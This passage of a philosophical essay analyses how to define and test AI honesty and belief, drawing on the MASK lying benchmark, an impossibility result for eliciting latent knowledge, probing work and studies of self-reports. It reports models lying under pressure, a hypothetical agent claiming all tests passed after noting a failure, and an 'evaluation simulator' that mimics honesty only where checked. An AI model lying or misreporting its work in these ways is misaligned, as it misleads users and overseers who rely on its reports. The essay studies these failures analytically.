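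We need a quantifier to say that a system is honest in general, for the same reasons we need one to say "everything Mary believes is true". With only the schema, we couldn't deny the claim as a whole or use it in a longer sentence such as "If the system is honest, the company should rely on its safety reports".

To count lies, we must also be able to say when two of them are the same. For now, let a lie be anything the system says without believing it, and let L(p) be short for "S(p), and not B(p)". "The system told at least two lies" is then:

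> ∃p ∃q (L(p), L(q), and the proposition that p is not the proposition that q)

This uses Prior's connective, so it doesn't treat contents as objects. On the relational reading, we would use two object variables and say that x is not identical to y. On either reading, the number of lies depends on how finely we divide contents. A system that says that 2+2=5 and that 2+2=7 has told two lies if contents are structured propositions, but only one if they are sets of possible worlds, because both contents are then the empty set.

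We can avoid that question by counting the occasions on which the system lied. Occasions are events, and we can accept events as objects without accepting contents as objects. But this count can differ greatly from a count by content. If a system tells a hundred users that a drug is safe, without believing it, it lies on a hundred occasions but tells only one lie by content.

| Task | Schema | ∀p with operators | ∀x with objects |
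|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one answer | yes | yes | yes |
| Report a lie whose content is unknown | no | yes | yes |
| Say, deny or suppose that the system is honest | only assert instances | yes | yes |
| Count lies by content | only lies we can list | yes, with Prior's connective | yes, with identity |

A definition of honesty that covers more than a list of examples must quantify over contents in some way, but this doesn't require the contents to be objects. A follower of Quine will say that ∀p ranges over objects too, but that is a claim about quantifiers in general and isn't specific to honesty.

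### Honesty as the absence of a bug

*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing AI systems for dishonesty the way software engineers test programs for defects. It defines an honesty bug as an explicit claim that conflicts with the system's own judgment at the time, in a situation where the system has to communicate faithfully. If an AI agent playing a werewolf in the game Werewolf claims to be a villager, that is not an honesty bug, because the game permits deception.

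In their formula, a stance is 1 if a judgment or an output affirms a proposition and 0 if it negates it. Where faithful communication is required, there is an honesty bug if:

> ∃p (the stance of the system's judgment on p ≠ the stance of its output on p)

The variable p ranges only over propositions on which both stances are determinate. The output must explicitly affirm or negate p, so the definition excludes hints, omissions and differences in confidence. If the system's judgment changes during reasoning, only its judgment at the time of its final claim counts.

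Although Xiao and colleagues use the letter p, the variable stands in the place of a name here, since "the stance on ..." needs a noun phrase after it. But we can easily rewrite the formula with operators. Let J mean "the system judges that":

> ∃p ((J(p) and S(not p)) or (J(not p) and S(p)))

Nothing is lost in the translation, so the definition doesn't require judged contents to be objects.

The restriction to determinate stances matters more. Suppose an agent reports that all the tests passed without having formed any view about whether they did. It has said something it doesn't believe, so it isn't honest by any of our three forms. But its judgment has no stance on the claim, so there is no honesty bug. What the definition forbids is saying what one disbelieves:

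> ∀p (if S(p), then not B(not p))

If a system's beliefs are consistent, saying only what it believes guarantees that it never says what it disbelieves. The reverse holds only if the system has an opinion about everything it says. The weaker standard, never saying what it disbelieves, is easier to test because a tester has to find a conflicting belief rather than establish that a belief is absent. But a system can meet that standard while making confident claims about matters on which it has no view.

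Xiao and colleagues treat a system's written reasoning, when a tester can read it, as direct evidence of its judgment. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent writes in its reasoning that one test failed and then reports that all of them passed. If the tester has only the log that records the failure, the report is false but the verdict on honesty is "inconclusive", because honesty depends on what the agent judged to have happened, which the log doesn't show.

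### Honesty about facts that the questioner cannot observe

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers can't check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical version of this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the environment with a causal model, which is a set of variables and the causal links between them. The agent has its own model, which represents its beliefs about the environment. A question names a variable, and an answer gives a value for it.

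Their example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. When it answers a question about sunshine, which nobody has measured, there are two standards it can meet:

An answer y is truthful if and only if the variable has the value y. The answer is honest if and only if the agent's own model assigns no other value a higher probability, given what the agent observes.

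The definition of truthfulness refers to the environment, while the definition of honesty refers only to the agent's model of it. An agent is truthful overall if all its answers are truthful, including those it would give if the environment changed, and the same rule applies to honesty.

These definitions suggest a way of generalising that is missing from our three forms:

> For every variable Y and every value y, if the agent says that Y has the value y, then the agent believes that Y has the value y.

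The quantifiers here are first-order, because Y and y take the place of names. But they range over the things that the agent's statements are about, such as sunshine and temperature, not over the contents of the statements. We can therefore state a fairly general standard of honesty without propositional quantifiers or objects of belief.

This approach covers only statements that give the value of some variable, and Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that we may also want to ask about other things, such as what causes what. It also puts variables inside an opaque context, as in reports about Ralph and Ortcutt. If "the wind at the station" and "the reading of the jammed device" were two names for one variable, the agent might believe different things about it under each name. Friedl and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each variable has only one name and that the agent's model has the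 same variables as the environment. They leave open what an honest answer would be if the agent's model contained nothing corresponding to the question.

Their standard is also more permissive than "says only what it believes". Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the weather reporter gives sunshine a probability of 40%, cloud 35% and rain 25%. "Sunshine" is then the honest answer, although the reporter thinks the sun probably isn't shining. This is reasonable if everyone understands the answer as a best guess, but some people would call it a lie if it is a flat assertion.

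Friedl and colleagues also prove a result showing why testing instances isn't enough. Suppose an evaluator rewards the agent for correct answers and makes no mistakes during training, but would make mistakes in some other situation. An honest agent does well in training, and so does an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider correct. If the training method doesn't favor either of two agents that do equally well, it may produce the simulator. Both agents may satisfy every instance of the honesty standard that the developers can check, even though only the honest agent satisfies the standard in general.

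### Testing models under pressure

Language models are often given a reason to say something they don't believe, for example when a user asks for a misleading press statement. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests how often they do this. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each pairs an incomplete proposition, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%", with a prompt that gives the model an incentive to complete it falsely.

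To find out what a model believes, they also ask it the question neutrally three times. If it is a yes-or-no question, they then ask two related ones. A second model reads all the answers and works out how each one completes the proposition. If the neutral answers don't agree, the tested model counts as having no belief. If they do agree, the shared answer is its belief, B, and the answer it gave under pressure is its statement, S. The tested model lies if S ≠ B. They measure accuracy separately, by comparing B with the facts.

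Ren and colleagues skip the neutral questions for one group of examples because the instructions to the model already contain the relevant facts. These examples make up 27% of the private set, according to Scale Labs' benchmark page, *MASK*. For them, the test relies on the assumption that the model believes what is in its instructions.

Their official definition of lying also requires an intention to make someone believe the statement. They don't check for this intention separately, but try to write scenarios in which a false answer would plausibly mislead someone. Wang and colleagues drop the requirement. Under their definition, a model lies if it answers "Toronto" when instructed to name the capital of France incorrectly, even though it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

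Of the ten prominent models in their main comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63.0%. But a model that doesn't lie may have evaded the question or had no belief. The full results, from which we can calculate the last three columns, show how much this matters:

| Model | Honest | Lies | Neither | Does not lie | Honest, as a share of honest answers and lies |
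|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 32.9% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51.5% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lies less often than the other three, so it scores best if we count everything except lies as honest. But most of the time it either evades or has no settled belief. MASK's measure of lying, like the definition of an honesty bug, reflects the weaker standard of not saying what one disbelieves.

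Ren and colleagues also found that models trained with more computing power lied more, with a rank correlation of about −0.6 between computing power and honesty. The correlation weakened when they excluded cases where a model had no belief, so part of the trend arises because larger models have more beliefs to contradict.

### What the lying rate counts

MASK's lying rate is the share of examples in which the model lies, not a count of sentences or believed propositions. An answer that contains five false sentences counts as one lie at most, because MASK scores only the proposition chosen in advance. If two examples used the same proposition, a model that lied in both would count as lying twice. In a stricter version, Ren and colleagues run each prompt ten times and count the example as a lie if the model lies in any run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate then rises from 26.6% to 42.1%, although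 the number of propositions is the same.

The test therefore doesn't need to quantify over everything a model believes. Each example checks one instance of a schema, and the lying rate is a count of examples. This makes the rate usable, but it doesn't measure what proportion of a model's statements are lies in ordinary use, or how many different things the model lies about.

The count also depends on what we take a model to have said. Some MASK prompts contain an unfinished draft with a false claim in it and ask the model to continue. In one such example reported in *Just Ask Jev* (2026), the model continued a draft which claimed that George Washington Carver was best known for inventing peanut butter. An automated lie detector treated the continuation as an assertion of that claim, but the reference judge found that the model hadn't committed itself. Eleven of the detector's 13 false alarms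 on such examples were disagreements of this kind, about whether the model had asserted anything rather than about what it believed.

Scores have risen a good deal since the benchmark came out. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the 500 private examples lists a top score of 96.28%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.33% with its thinking mode on. The top score was already 96.13% in the version that Scale AI last updated in September 2025. Each score is the share of examples in which a model did not lie, so it includes evasive answers and cases where the model had no belief. Together, these make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model, so a score of 96% doesn't mean that a model said what it believed 96% of the time.

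*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of a safety report on the Claude models, reports MASK scores for newer models, with honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have not always been more honest. Anthropic, which makes these models, reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert claims that it knew to be false.

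"Honesty score" doesn't always mean the same thing, so it is easy to compare the wrong numbers. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses the term for the share of responses that are honest, not counting evasive ones. By that measure, Code World Model scores around 45% and gpt-oss-120b 88.3%. The report also uses a normalised score, which excludes cases where the evaluators can't identify what the model knows.

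### Handling reports of other people's beliefs

Whether a model can reason about belief reports is a separate question from whether it says what it believes. In *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact* (2025), Suzgun and colleagues tested this reasoning in 24 models with 13,000 questions. In some questions, a user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it. The answer is yes even if the belief is false, because "I believe that p" doesn't imply p. GPT-4o answered 98.2% of these questions correctly when the belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. When the belief was false, the newer models were right 95% of the time if the question attributed it to a third person, but only 62.6% of the time if it was the user's own.

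One plausible explanation is that models are strongly inclined to correct a user's mistake and so deny that the user believes it. That is still an error about the belief report. But it doesn't show that the models have no beliefs, since a person in a hurry to correct someone could make the same error. A perfect score wouldn't show that a model has beliefs either, because the answer to each question follows from its wording.

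*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a kind of belief report that the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed in 1942: "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." This could be true, since it often rains without our knowing. But asserting it is absurd, because by asserting that it is raining we present ourselves as believing it. The absurdity disappears if someone is only reading the words aloud from a worksheet.

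Zheng and colleagues turned each of 200 propositions into three sentences: one of Moore's kind, an ordinary one ("..., but that's okay") and a contradiction ("..., but it isn't"). They asked 12 models whether it made sense for a speaker to say each one. Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often, as people do. Rewording Moore's sentences made little difference, so the models hadn't just memorised a particular wording.

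In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read the first half of the sentence from a worksheet and add a comment of her own. This raised the models' acceptance of Moore's sentences by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning mode on and 40 with it off. Acceptance of the ordinary sentences changed by only 6 and 15 points. In a further control, Robin is in the same classroom but isn't reading when she says, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that". Acceptance of this sentence fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. So most models' judgments depended on whether Robin was asserting the sentence or reading it.

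Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these judgments by reasoning about why a speaker would say the sentence. They described 12 situations that differed in what Robin believed, what evidence she had and what she was doing. Each model rated what Robin would say in each situation and, separately, which situations she might be in given what she had said. If a model interprets speech by reasoning about speakers, the two sets of ratings should match. When it is given Moore's sentence, it should rate as plausible only situations in which it expects Robin to say it.

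The speaker and listener ratings usually didn't match. In one situation, engineers have shown that a glass skywalk is safe, but Robin can't bring herself to believe it. As speakers, most models predicted that she would say it was not safe, following her belief rather than her evidence. As listeners, many still rated Moore's sentence as something a person in her position could say. With reasoning on, the models accepted as listeners 27% to 58% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family. With reasoning off, they accepted 2% to 34%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences. In support, they note that the Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in over 89% of their written reasoning, though they warn that such reasoning may not show how a model reaches its answer.

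The questions are all about Robin's beliefs. Most models expect Robin to assert only what she believes, but they may not follow that rule themselves. MASK tests their own conduct more directly, but not whether they can state or apply the rule, so a model could do well on either test and badly on the other.

### A statement that an honest system cannot truthfully make

Moore's sentence also creates a problem for an honest system. If the system honestly says "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining", then it believes the whole sentence. If it therefore also believes the first half, the second half is false, so the system has a false belief. This argument needs only a weak closure assumption, that a system that believes "A and C" also believes A, and it doesn't need a propositional quantifier.

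A more general statement leads to a false belief without any closure. The following case is an illustration and not something that a real system has said. Suppose a system says only this:

> Nothing I am now saying is something I believe.

Let S now mean "the system is now saying that", and let N be short for the content of the statement:

> ∀p (if S(p), then not B(p))

If the system is honest, we can reason as follows:

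> 1. S(N). (this is what it says)
>
> 2. ∀p (if S(p), then B(p)). (it is honest)
>
> 3. B(N). (from 1 and 2, by universal instantiation)
>
> 4. If N, then: if S(N), then not B(N). (universal instantiation)
>
> 5. Not N. (from 1, 3 and 4)
>
> 6. ∃p (B(p) and not p). (from 3 and 5, by existential generalisation)

So an honest system that makes this statement has a false belief. In lines 3 and 4, we replace p with N, which itself quantifies over everything the system says. We assume nothing about how well the system reasons or whether it knows what it believes. The proof also doesn't use the fact that the system says nothing else.

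If the only thing a system says is N, "Nothing I am saying is something I believe," then N is true if the system doesn't believe it and false if it does. The system can therefore be honest or truthful in saying N, but not both. This isn't a contradiction, because an honest system can be wrong. Unlike Mary's thought at noon in Prior's theorem, N doesn't require the system to say or think anything else. But if the system believes N, and also believes that it is saying N and that it believes N, then closure under logic will make it believe that N is false as well, and its beliefs will be contradictory. A system that reasons this well and has consistent beliefs therefore can't honestly say N.

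If we treat belief as a relation to objects instead of as an operator, the proof is almost the same, but it uses a name for N. In the last line, "the system has a false belief" becomes "for some x, the system believes x and x is not true". Deriving this line requires a rule for inferring that N is not true from "not N". The standard of honesty contains no truth predicate, but on the relational reading we need one to say that the system has a false belief.

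Restricting the quantifiers changes the result. If we rank propositions as Russell did, N covers only statements of lower rank, so it doesn't cover N. The system says nothing of lower rank, so N is true, and if the system is honest, its belief in N is true. On Bacon's restriction, line 3 doesn't follow from line 2, because p comes after "is saying that". We could assert that instance of the honesty schema separately and still conclude that the system believes N, but we couldn't show that N is false.

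Real systems are more likely to say the opposite: "Everything I am now saying is something I believe." If the system says nothing else, this is true exactly when the system believes it. An honest system and a dishonest one can both say it, so it gives us no reason to think the system is honest. Asking about a particular earlier answer can be more informative. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure to lie and asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers in their test, its admissions and denials of lying agreed with the test's verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases.

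## Whether tests of consistency must identify the beliefs they compare

A tester who wants to know whether an AI system contradicts itself has to compare two of its answers and decide whether they conflict. There are at least three standards for deciding this:

> Sentence standard: There is no sentence that the system both accepts and denies.
>
> Content standard: There is no p such that the system believes that p and also believes that it is not the case that p.
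>
> Thing standard: There is no thing that the system believes both to have and to lack some property.

Someone who reasons well can still have beliefs that are consistent when compared as sentences but inconsistent when compared by the things they are about. Ralph accepts "The man in the brown hat is a spy" and denies "The man at the beach is a spy". Both sentences are about Ortcutt, so Ralph believes of one man that he is a spy and that he is not. Pierre accepts "Londres est jolie" and denies "London is pretty", so he believes of one city that it is pretty and that it is not.

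Whether the two men meet the content standard depends on what contents are. On Salmon's view neither does, but in Aloni's model Ralph does.

A reasonable believer can even fail the sentence standard. Peter, who thinks Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician are two men, accepts and denies the same string of words, "Paderewski had musical talent". If we say he uses two names with the same spelling, we have to know what he means by each sentence before we can tell whether he has contradicted himself.

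Someone can also fail the content standard without failing the thing standard, by believing that there are spies and that there are no spies. Neither belief is about anyone in particular. In symbols, a system fails the thing standard if:

> ∃x ∃F (the system believes x to be F, and the system believes x not to be F)

The variables replace a name and an adjective, not a sentence. So we can state the thing standard without quantifying over what the system believes, but to apply it we must know which things the system's words stand for.

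### Which standard suits an AI system

Suppose a medical assistant tells one user that an overdose of paracetamol can damage the liver, and tells another that an overdose of acetaminophen cannot. Paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug. The assistant meets the sentence standard, because it hasn't affirmed and denied the same sentence, but it has given the second user dangerous advice. To protect users we need the thing standard, which compares what the assistant says about the drug under either name. A patient is in the same danger whether the assistant reasoned badly or didn't know that the two names refer to the same drug.

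The difference matters to the developer who has to repair the fault. An assistant that doesn't know the names go together lacks a fact. One that does know and still gives both answers has failed to use what it knows. To find out which it is, the tester can ask about the identity as well, and see whether the assistant accepts all of these:

> An overdose of paracetamol can damage the liver.
>
> An overdose of acetaminophen cannot damage the liver.
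>
> Paracetamol is acetaminophen.

First-order logic is enough to show that these sentences can't all be true, so we don't have to decide whether the sentence about paracetamol has the same content as the corresponding one about acetaminophen. If the assistant rejects the identity, it is in Ralph's position. The method also works for paraphrases and translations, where the tester asks whether one sentence is true if and only if the other is.

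The assistant may accept the identity only when a question mentions both names. A tester can check this by asking the questions in separate conversations and then together in one. If the conflict disappears in the single conversation, the assistant had the information but didn't apply it without a reminder.

### What the usual tests presuppose

The simplest test is to ask a question and its negation, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether Paris is not the capital of France. The tester has to recognise one sentence as the negation of the other and assume that the words keep their meaning, but doesn't have to say what the sentences mean.

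Testing consistency across paraphrases requires more, because the tester must judge which sentences mean the same thing. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) hold that rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the belief we attribute to a model. Some of their examples differ only in logical form, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French" and the same sentence with its halves reversed. But to recognize that "the cup is to the right of the dog" means the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup", a tester also has to know how left and right are related.

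Another of their pairs is "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven". They would find it capricious of a model to have very different beliefs about these. But the second sentence is weaker, since it would be true even if the numbers were equal. The sentences have the same content if contents are sets of possible worlds, but not if contents are structured propositions. If contents are structured, a model that accepted only the weaker sentence would be bad at arithmetic but not inconsistent. So a tester who puts this pair in a paraphrase test has already taken a view about how finely to divide beliefs.

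Measurements of confidence involve similar judgments. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three common methods. Researchers can ask a model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, ask who directed the film many times and count the answers, or read off the probability the model gives to "True" when asked if the claim is true or false. Each method yields a number that researchers treat as the model's confidence in one proposition. If 40 answers out of 100 are "David Fincher", the estimate is about 40%. Suppose another ten are "the director of *Se7en*", who is also Fincher. The estimate should rise to 50% only if we count answers by the man they pick out rather than by their words. Keeling and Street also warn that models may have degrees of confidence that none of these methods measures correctly.

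Translation tests assume that a sentence in one language has the same content as a sentence in another. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) discusses relevant evidence from attempts to edit a model's beliefs. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for the internal activity that led the language model GPT-J to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They disrupted the model's processing of "The Eiffel Tower", restored the original activity one part at a time, and checked which parts brought "Paris" back. After they retrained a layer identified this way, the model placed the tower in Rome and advised people to fly there to see it.

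However, the edit did not work in reverse. Given "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". It also processed "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. Chalmers concludes that the method does not seem to find a robust representation of a concept or proposition. This could mean that the model has no single belief that it expresses in both languages, or that it has one but the method finds only something tied to particular words.

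### Sameness of content without propositions

A tester can judge that two sentences have the same content without treating that content as an object. The judgment can be about the sentences alone, so a test with 500 pairs of paraphrases needs 500 such judgments but doesn't need propositions. Alternatively, the tester can use Prior's connective for sameness of content. Either way, specifying when two sentences have the same content is as hard as specifying when two propositions are the same.

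If saying the same thing is an equivalence relation, we can easily reintroduce propositions as groups of sentences that say the same thing. An equivalence relation holds between each sentence and itself, and holds in both directions if it holds in one. It is also transitive, so if A says the same as B and B says the same as C, then A says the same as C. But testers who accept close paraphrases are using a relation that isn't transitive. "The medicine is safe" is close to "the medicine is unlikely to harm you", which is close to "the medicine rarely harms people", which is close to "the medicine harms a few people". By the end of this chain, the meaning has changed enough to matter to a patient, although no single step seems to change it much. We therefore can't sort these sentences into groups in a way that respects every judgment of closeness.

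Testers must also be careful about what they infer from a failed paraphrase test. Suppose A and A* say the same thing, and a model accepts A but not A*. If we take acceptance to show belief, and failure to accept to show lack of belief, we conclude that the model both believes and does not believe the same thing. The contradiction is in our description of the model, as it was in the report that Pierre does and does not believe that London is pretty. Prior's axioms rule out such a description, because they let us replace A with A* in any belief report.

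The problem also arises with probabilities. A model that gives "True" a probability of 90% for one wording and 40% for another can't be both 90% and 40% confident in a single content. We should record both results as facts about how the model responds to two sentences, and only then ask whether it has a settled belief. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly hold that the less coherent a model's responses are, the less reason we have to attribute a belief to it at all.

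### Four conditions for attributing beliefs to a model

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for beliefs inside the model, because its behaviour is limited and we can't reward it for honest answers as we can reward people. Researchers often do this with a probe, a separate program that takes in some of the model's internal activity as it processes a sentence, and classifies the sentence as one the model represents as true or as false. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling what a probe finds belief-like, each of which can be met to a different degree.

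Accuracy requires the probe's results to be mostly true on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Otherwise we would have no reason to explain the model's success by its beliefs. But a probe can meet this condition by accident. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained accurate probes on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

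Coherence requires the beliefs to be roughly consistent, or to obey the laws of probability if they come in degrees. It also requires the same method of measurement to work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". We can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not be confident both that it is and that it is not. Coherence is not enough, because a probe might detect whether a sentence is true in some other possible world. Its results would be consistent but would not tell us what the model believes about the actual world.

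Uniformity requires one way of reading the model's internal activity to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Some evidence suggests that models don't meet this requirement. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that models seemed to represent truth differently in positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein say that uniformity is a practical requirement, and that better methods could reveal a pattern that current probes miss.

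Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it answers. Marks and Tegmark tested this by changing a model's internal activity so that it represented a true sentence as false, then checking whether its answers changed accordingly.

None of these conditions requires the contents of beliefs to be objects. A probe finds a representation, which is an object inside the model. This representation is different from what the model believes, just as Ralph's notion of the man at the beach is different from what Ralph believes about him. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether coherence applies to sentences or propositions. They observe that most work has used sentences, and suggest studying how a model itself represents possibilities.

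Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, infer a language model's priorities from its choices. They had models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They then fitted a statistical model to the choices on 400 problems and used it to predict choices on new problems and identify the attribute that contributed most to each predicted choice. The statistical model correctly predicted 80.4% of the choices across four model families, each tested with two settings. But the attribute the language model named as most important matched the inferred one only 61.0% of the time.

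This comparison is between a statement by the model and a number in a statistical formula, which Freedman and Toni interpret as showing, for example, that safety mattered most. They therefore have to decide what content the behaviour supports before they can compare it with the report. Some of the disagreement may come from their statistical model, which gets about a fifth of the choices wrong. Still, the AI models didn't name attributes at random, since they named the symmetry of the drug's packaging in only 0.3% of the cases where it was one of the attributes.

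### What one entry in a log of beliefs would be

Chalmers sets a more ambitious goal, which he calls thought logging. A program would take a description of an AI system's internal workings and list the system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. In his example of a system playing chess, one line of the log is "Judge (credence 0.8): If I move Qf8, I will win". The log has to record the attitude as well as the content, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

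A complete log of a system's attitudes would probably be infinite. A system that believes that snow is white arguably also believes that snow is white or grass is blue, that snow is white or pigs fly, and so on. Chalmers suggests restricting the log to the attitudes active at a given time, to the most important ones, or to answers to particular queries.

For a possible format, Chalmers turns to David Lewis, who described the task of working out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from the physical facts about him. Each entry in Lewis's format gives an attitude, its degree, a time, and the proposition that a certain sentence expresses in a certain context. The format refers to propositions, but we can rewrite it for the operator reading:

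> At time t, Karl believes to degree d that snow is white.

"Karl", "t" and "d" occupy the positions of names, and a sentence gives the content. Nothing is lost as long as we have a suitable sentence.

Cochinescu's *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) describes a working program that keeps much simpler records. It stores each claim as a subject, an attribute and a value, with a confidence score and a label for its source, such as the language model or the user. The program accepts a user's correction to a stored claim if the claim's confidence score is below 0.75 or if a separate collection of documents supports the user. In a trial with a small language model and 60 facts, it accepted 44% of true corrections to stored claims and 15% of false ones. It reports that it made a mistake only when it has a record of the change.

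Such a store makes contradictions easy to find, because two entries conflict if they have the same subject and attribute but different values. But this is close to the sentence standard. If Pierre's beliefs went into the store under "Londres" and "London", the entries would have different subjects and the program would find no conflict. Someone has to decide in advance that both names should lead to the same subject. The record also shows only what the program has stored, not whether the underlying language model believes it.

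Chalmers also wants a log to include contents that are not like sentences. A mouse may have a map-like representation of its surroundings, which can be accurate or inaccurate even though it isn't divided into separate claims. A network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello seems to have something similar. Li's team could tell from the network's internal activity which pieces were on which squares. When they changed that activity to represent a white piece on a square instead of a black one, the network's moves changed to fit the altered board.

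We could record the network's view of the board as 64 sentences, one for each square, or as a single diagram. The choice affects how many beliefs we count and which contradictions we can record, but not what the network represents. A list of sentences can include both "There is a black piece on e4" and "There is a white piece on e4", whereas a diagram with one space for each square can't show both.

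Chalmers allows that some contents may not be expressible in our language or the system's, and that we may need new notation for them. The operator reading can accommodate such notation too. A board diagram, for example, can be true or false of a position, so we can treat it as a new kind of sentence and put it after "the network believes that". The relational reading has an advantage only if we can name a content without having any notation that expresses it, for example as "whatever this pattern of activity represents". From an entry like that we would learn that the system has an attitude but not what its content is, so we couldn't check the entry against others.

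### Self-reports that change with the framing

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether a model's reports about its own state stay the same when its task is unchanged. Four models that were current in October 2025 had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission. With each action, they rated their state from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress"). They could also use a tool described as resetting their internal processing to a neutral state, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete.

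After using the tool, the models lowered their distress ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the 200 runs completed the task. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had smaller effects. The relieving description was enough to produce the drop even when the tool returned a neutral message. When told to ignore such language and report only on their progress, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still showed the effect, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool. Szeider counts all four models as failing, but the result for GPT-5.1 is weak because its ratings fell by only 0.38 points and the difference from the neutral tool was not statistically significant.

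A model that gives a rating of 5 and later a rating of 3 has described its state at two different times, and both ratings could be correct. They conflict only if we assume that they measure progress on the task, which did not change. Szeider allows that the tool's description may have changed something in the model, which the model then reported correctly, much as a patient who takes a sugar pill may really feel less pain. On either interpretation, the ratings are poor evidence about the task, but we can't call them inconsistent until we have decided what they are about.

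Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, found answers that look much more like contradictions. The final version of OLMo 2 1B, a small language model, answered each of several prompts 25 times. Asked whether it was conscious, it said no 23 times. When just asked for a one-word answer with no hedging, it said 15 times that it wasn't conscious and nine times that it was. Told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said 19 times that it was conscious. Asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life 24 times, with walks by a river or a jog in the park.

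Šekrst traced the denials to the model's training. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs less than once per billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the general text that stood in for OLMo's early training data, but about 2,664 times per billion in the example conversations its developers later trained it on. Šekrst argues that a self-report is evidence about a system's inner states only if it is about that system and depends on the state it describes. By this standard, the denials are no better as evidence than the assertions. The experiments covered only small models, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, so larger assistants may give steadier answers, though that steadiness could also come from training.

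### What "I" picks out

"I am conscious" and "I am not conscious" don't contradict each other if they come from different speakers, just as Mary's "I am hungry" doesn't contradict Tom's "I am not hungry". When a person says "I", there is usually only one candidate for what it refers to, but an AI system's "I" might refer to the model (the trained network that produces answers in many conversations), a single conversation, or a character that the model is portraying.

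Suppose a user discusses a contract with an assistant on Monday and starts a new conversation on Tuesday. The assistant says, "I have not seen your contract". If "I" picks out the conversation, this is true. If it picks out the model, it is false, since the same model processed the contract on Monday:

| What "I" picks out | "I have seen your contract" (Monday) | "I have not seen your contract" (Tuesday) | Do the two statements conflict? |
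|---|---|---|---|
| The model | true | false | yes |
| The conversation | true | true | no |

A tester who compares only the words would count this as a contradiction. Even if "I" refers to the model, the conflict need not show bad reasoning, because on Tuesday the assistant may have no access to what happened on Monday.

The diary is most naturally read as being about a character. If the "I" who jogs through the park is fictional, the diary doesn't conflict with a statement that the model is a computer program. Šekrst's results from earlier in training support this reading of some first-person text. Before OLMo had learned from example conversations, 74% of its first-person statements about being an AI came when it was continuing a story about a chatbot. Šekrst also removed the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, and the share of the final model's answers containing such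 statements fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. The self-description seems to be part of the assistant role, which the markers prompt the model to take on.

It is harder to explain away the conflict between the denials and assertions of consciousness in this way. Šekrst does not dispute the view that an assistant's "I" refers to the deployed system, and on that view the statements contradict each other. If each conversation instead has its own "I", the statements could all be true only if asking for a one-word answer made some conversations conscious that would not otherwise have been. This is hard to believe, so some of the reports are probably false, even if no single speaker has contradicted itself.

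A tester can try to avoid the problem by replacing "you" with a name and asking, for example, whether OLMo 2 1B is conscious. This specifies which system the question is about but may change which belief it tests. A system could have beliefs about OLMo 2 1B without realising that it is OLMo 2 1B, just as Perry had beliefs about the shopper with the torn sack before he realised that he was that shopper. To distinguish a contradiction from a failure to recognise itself, the tester could ask both questions and also ask the system whether it is OLMo 2 1B, just as one can ask whether paracetamol is acetaminophen.

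### Whether a report and the behaviour have a common cause

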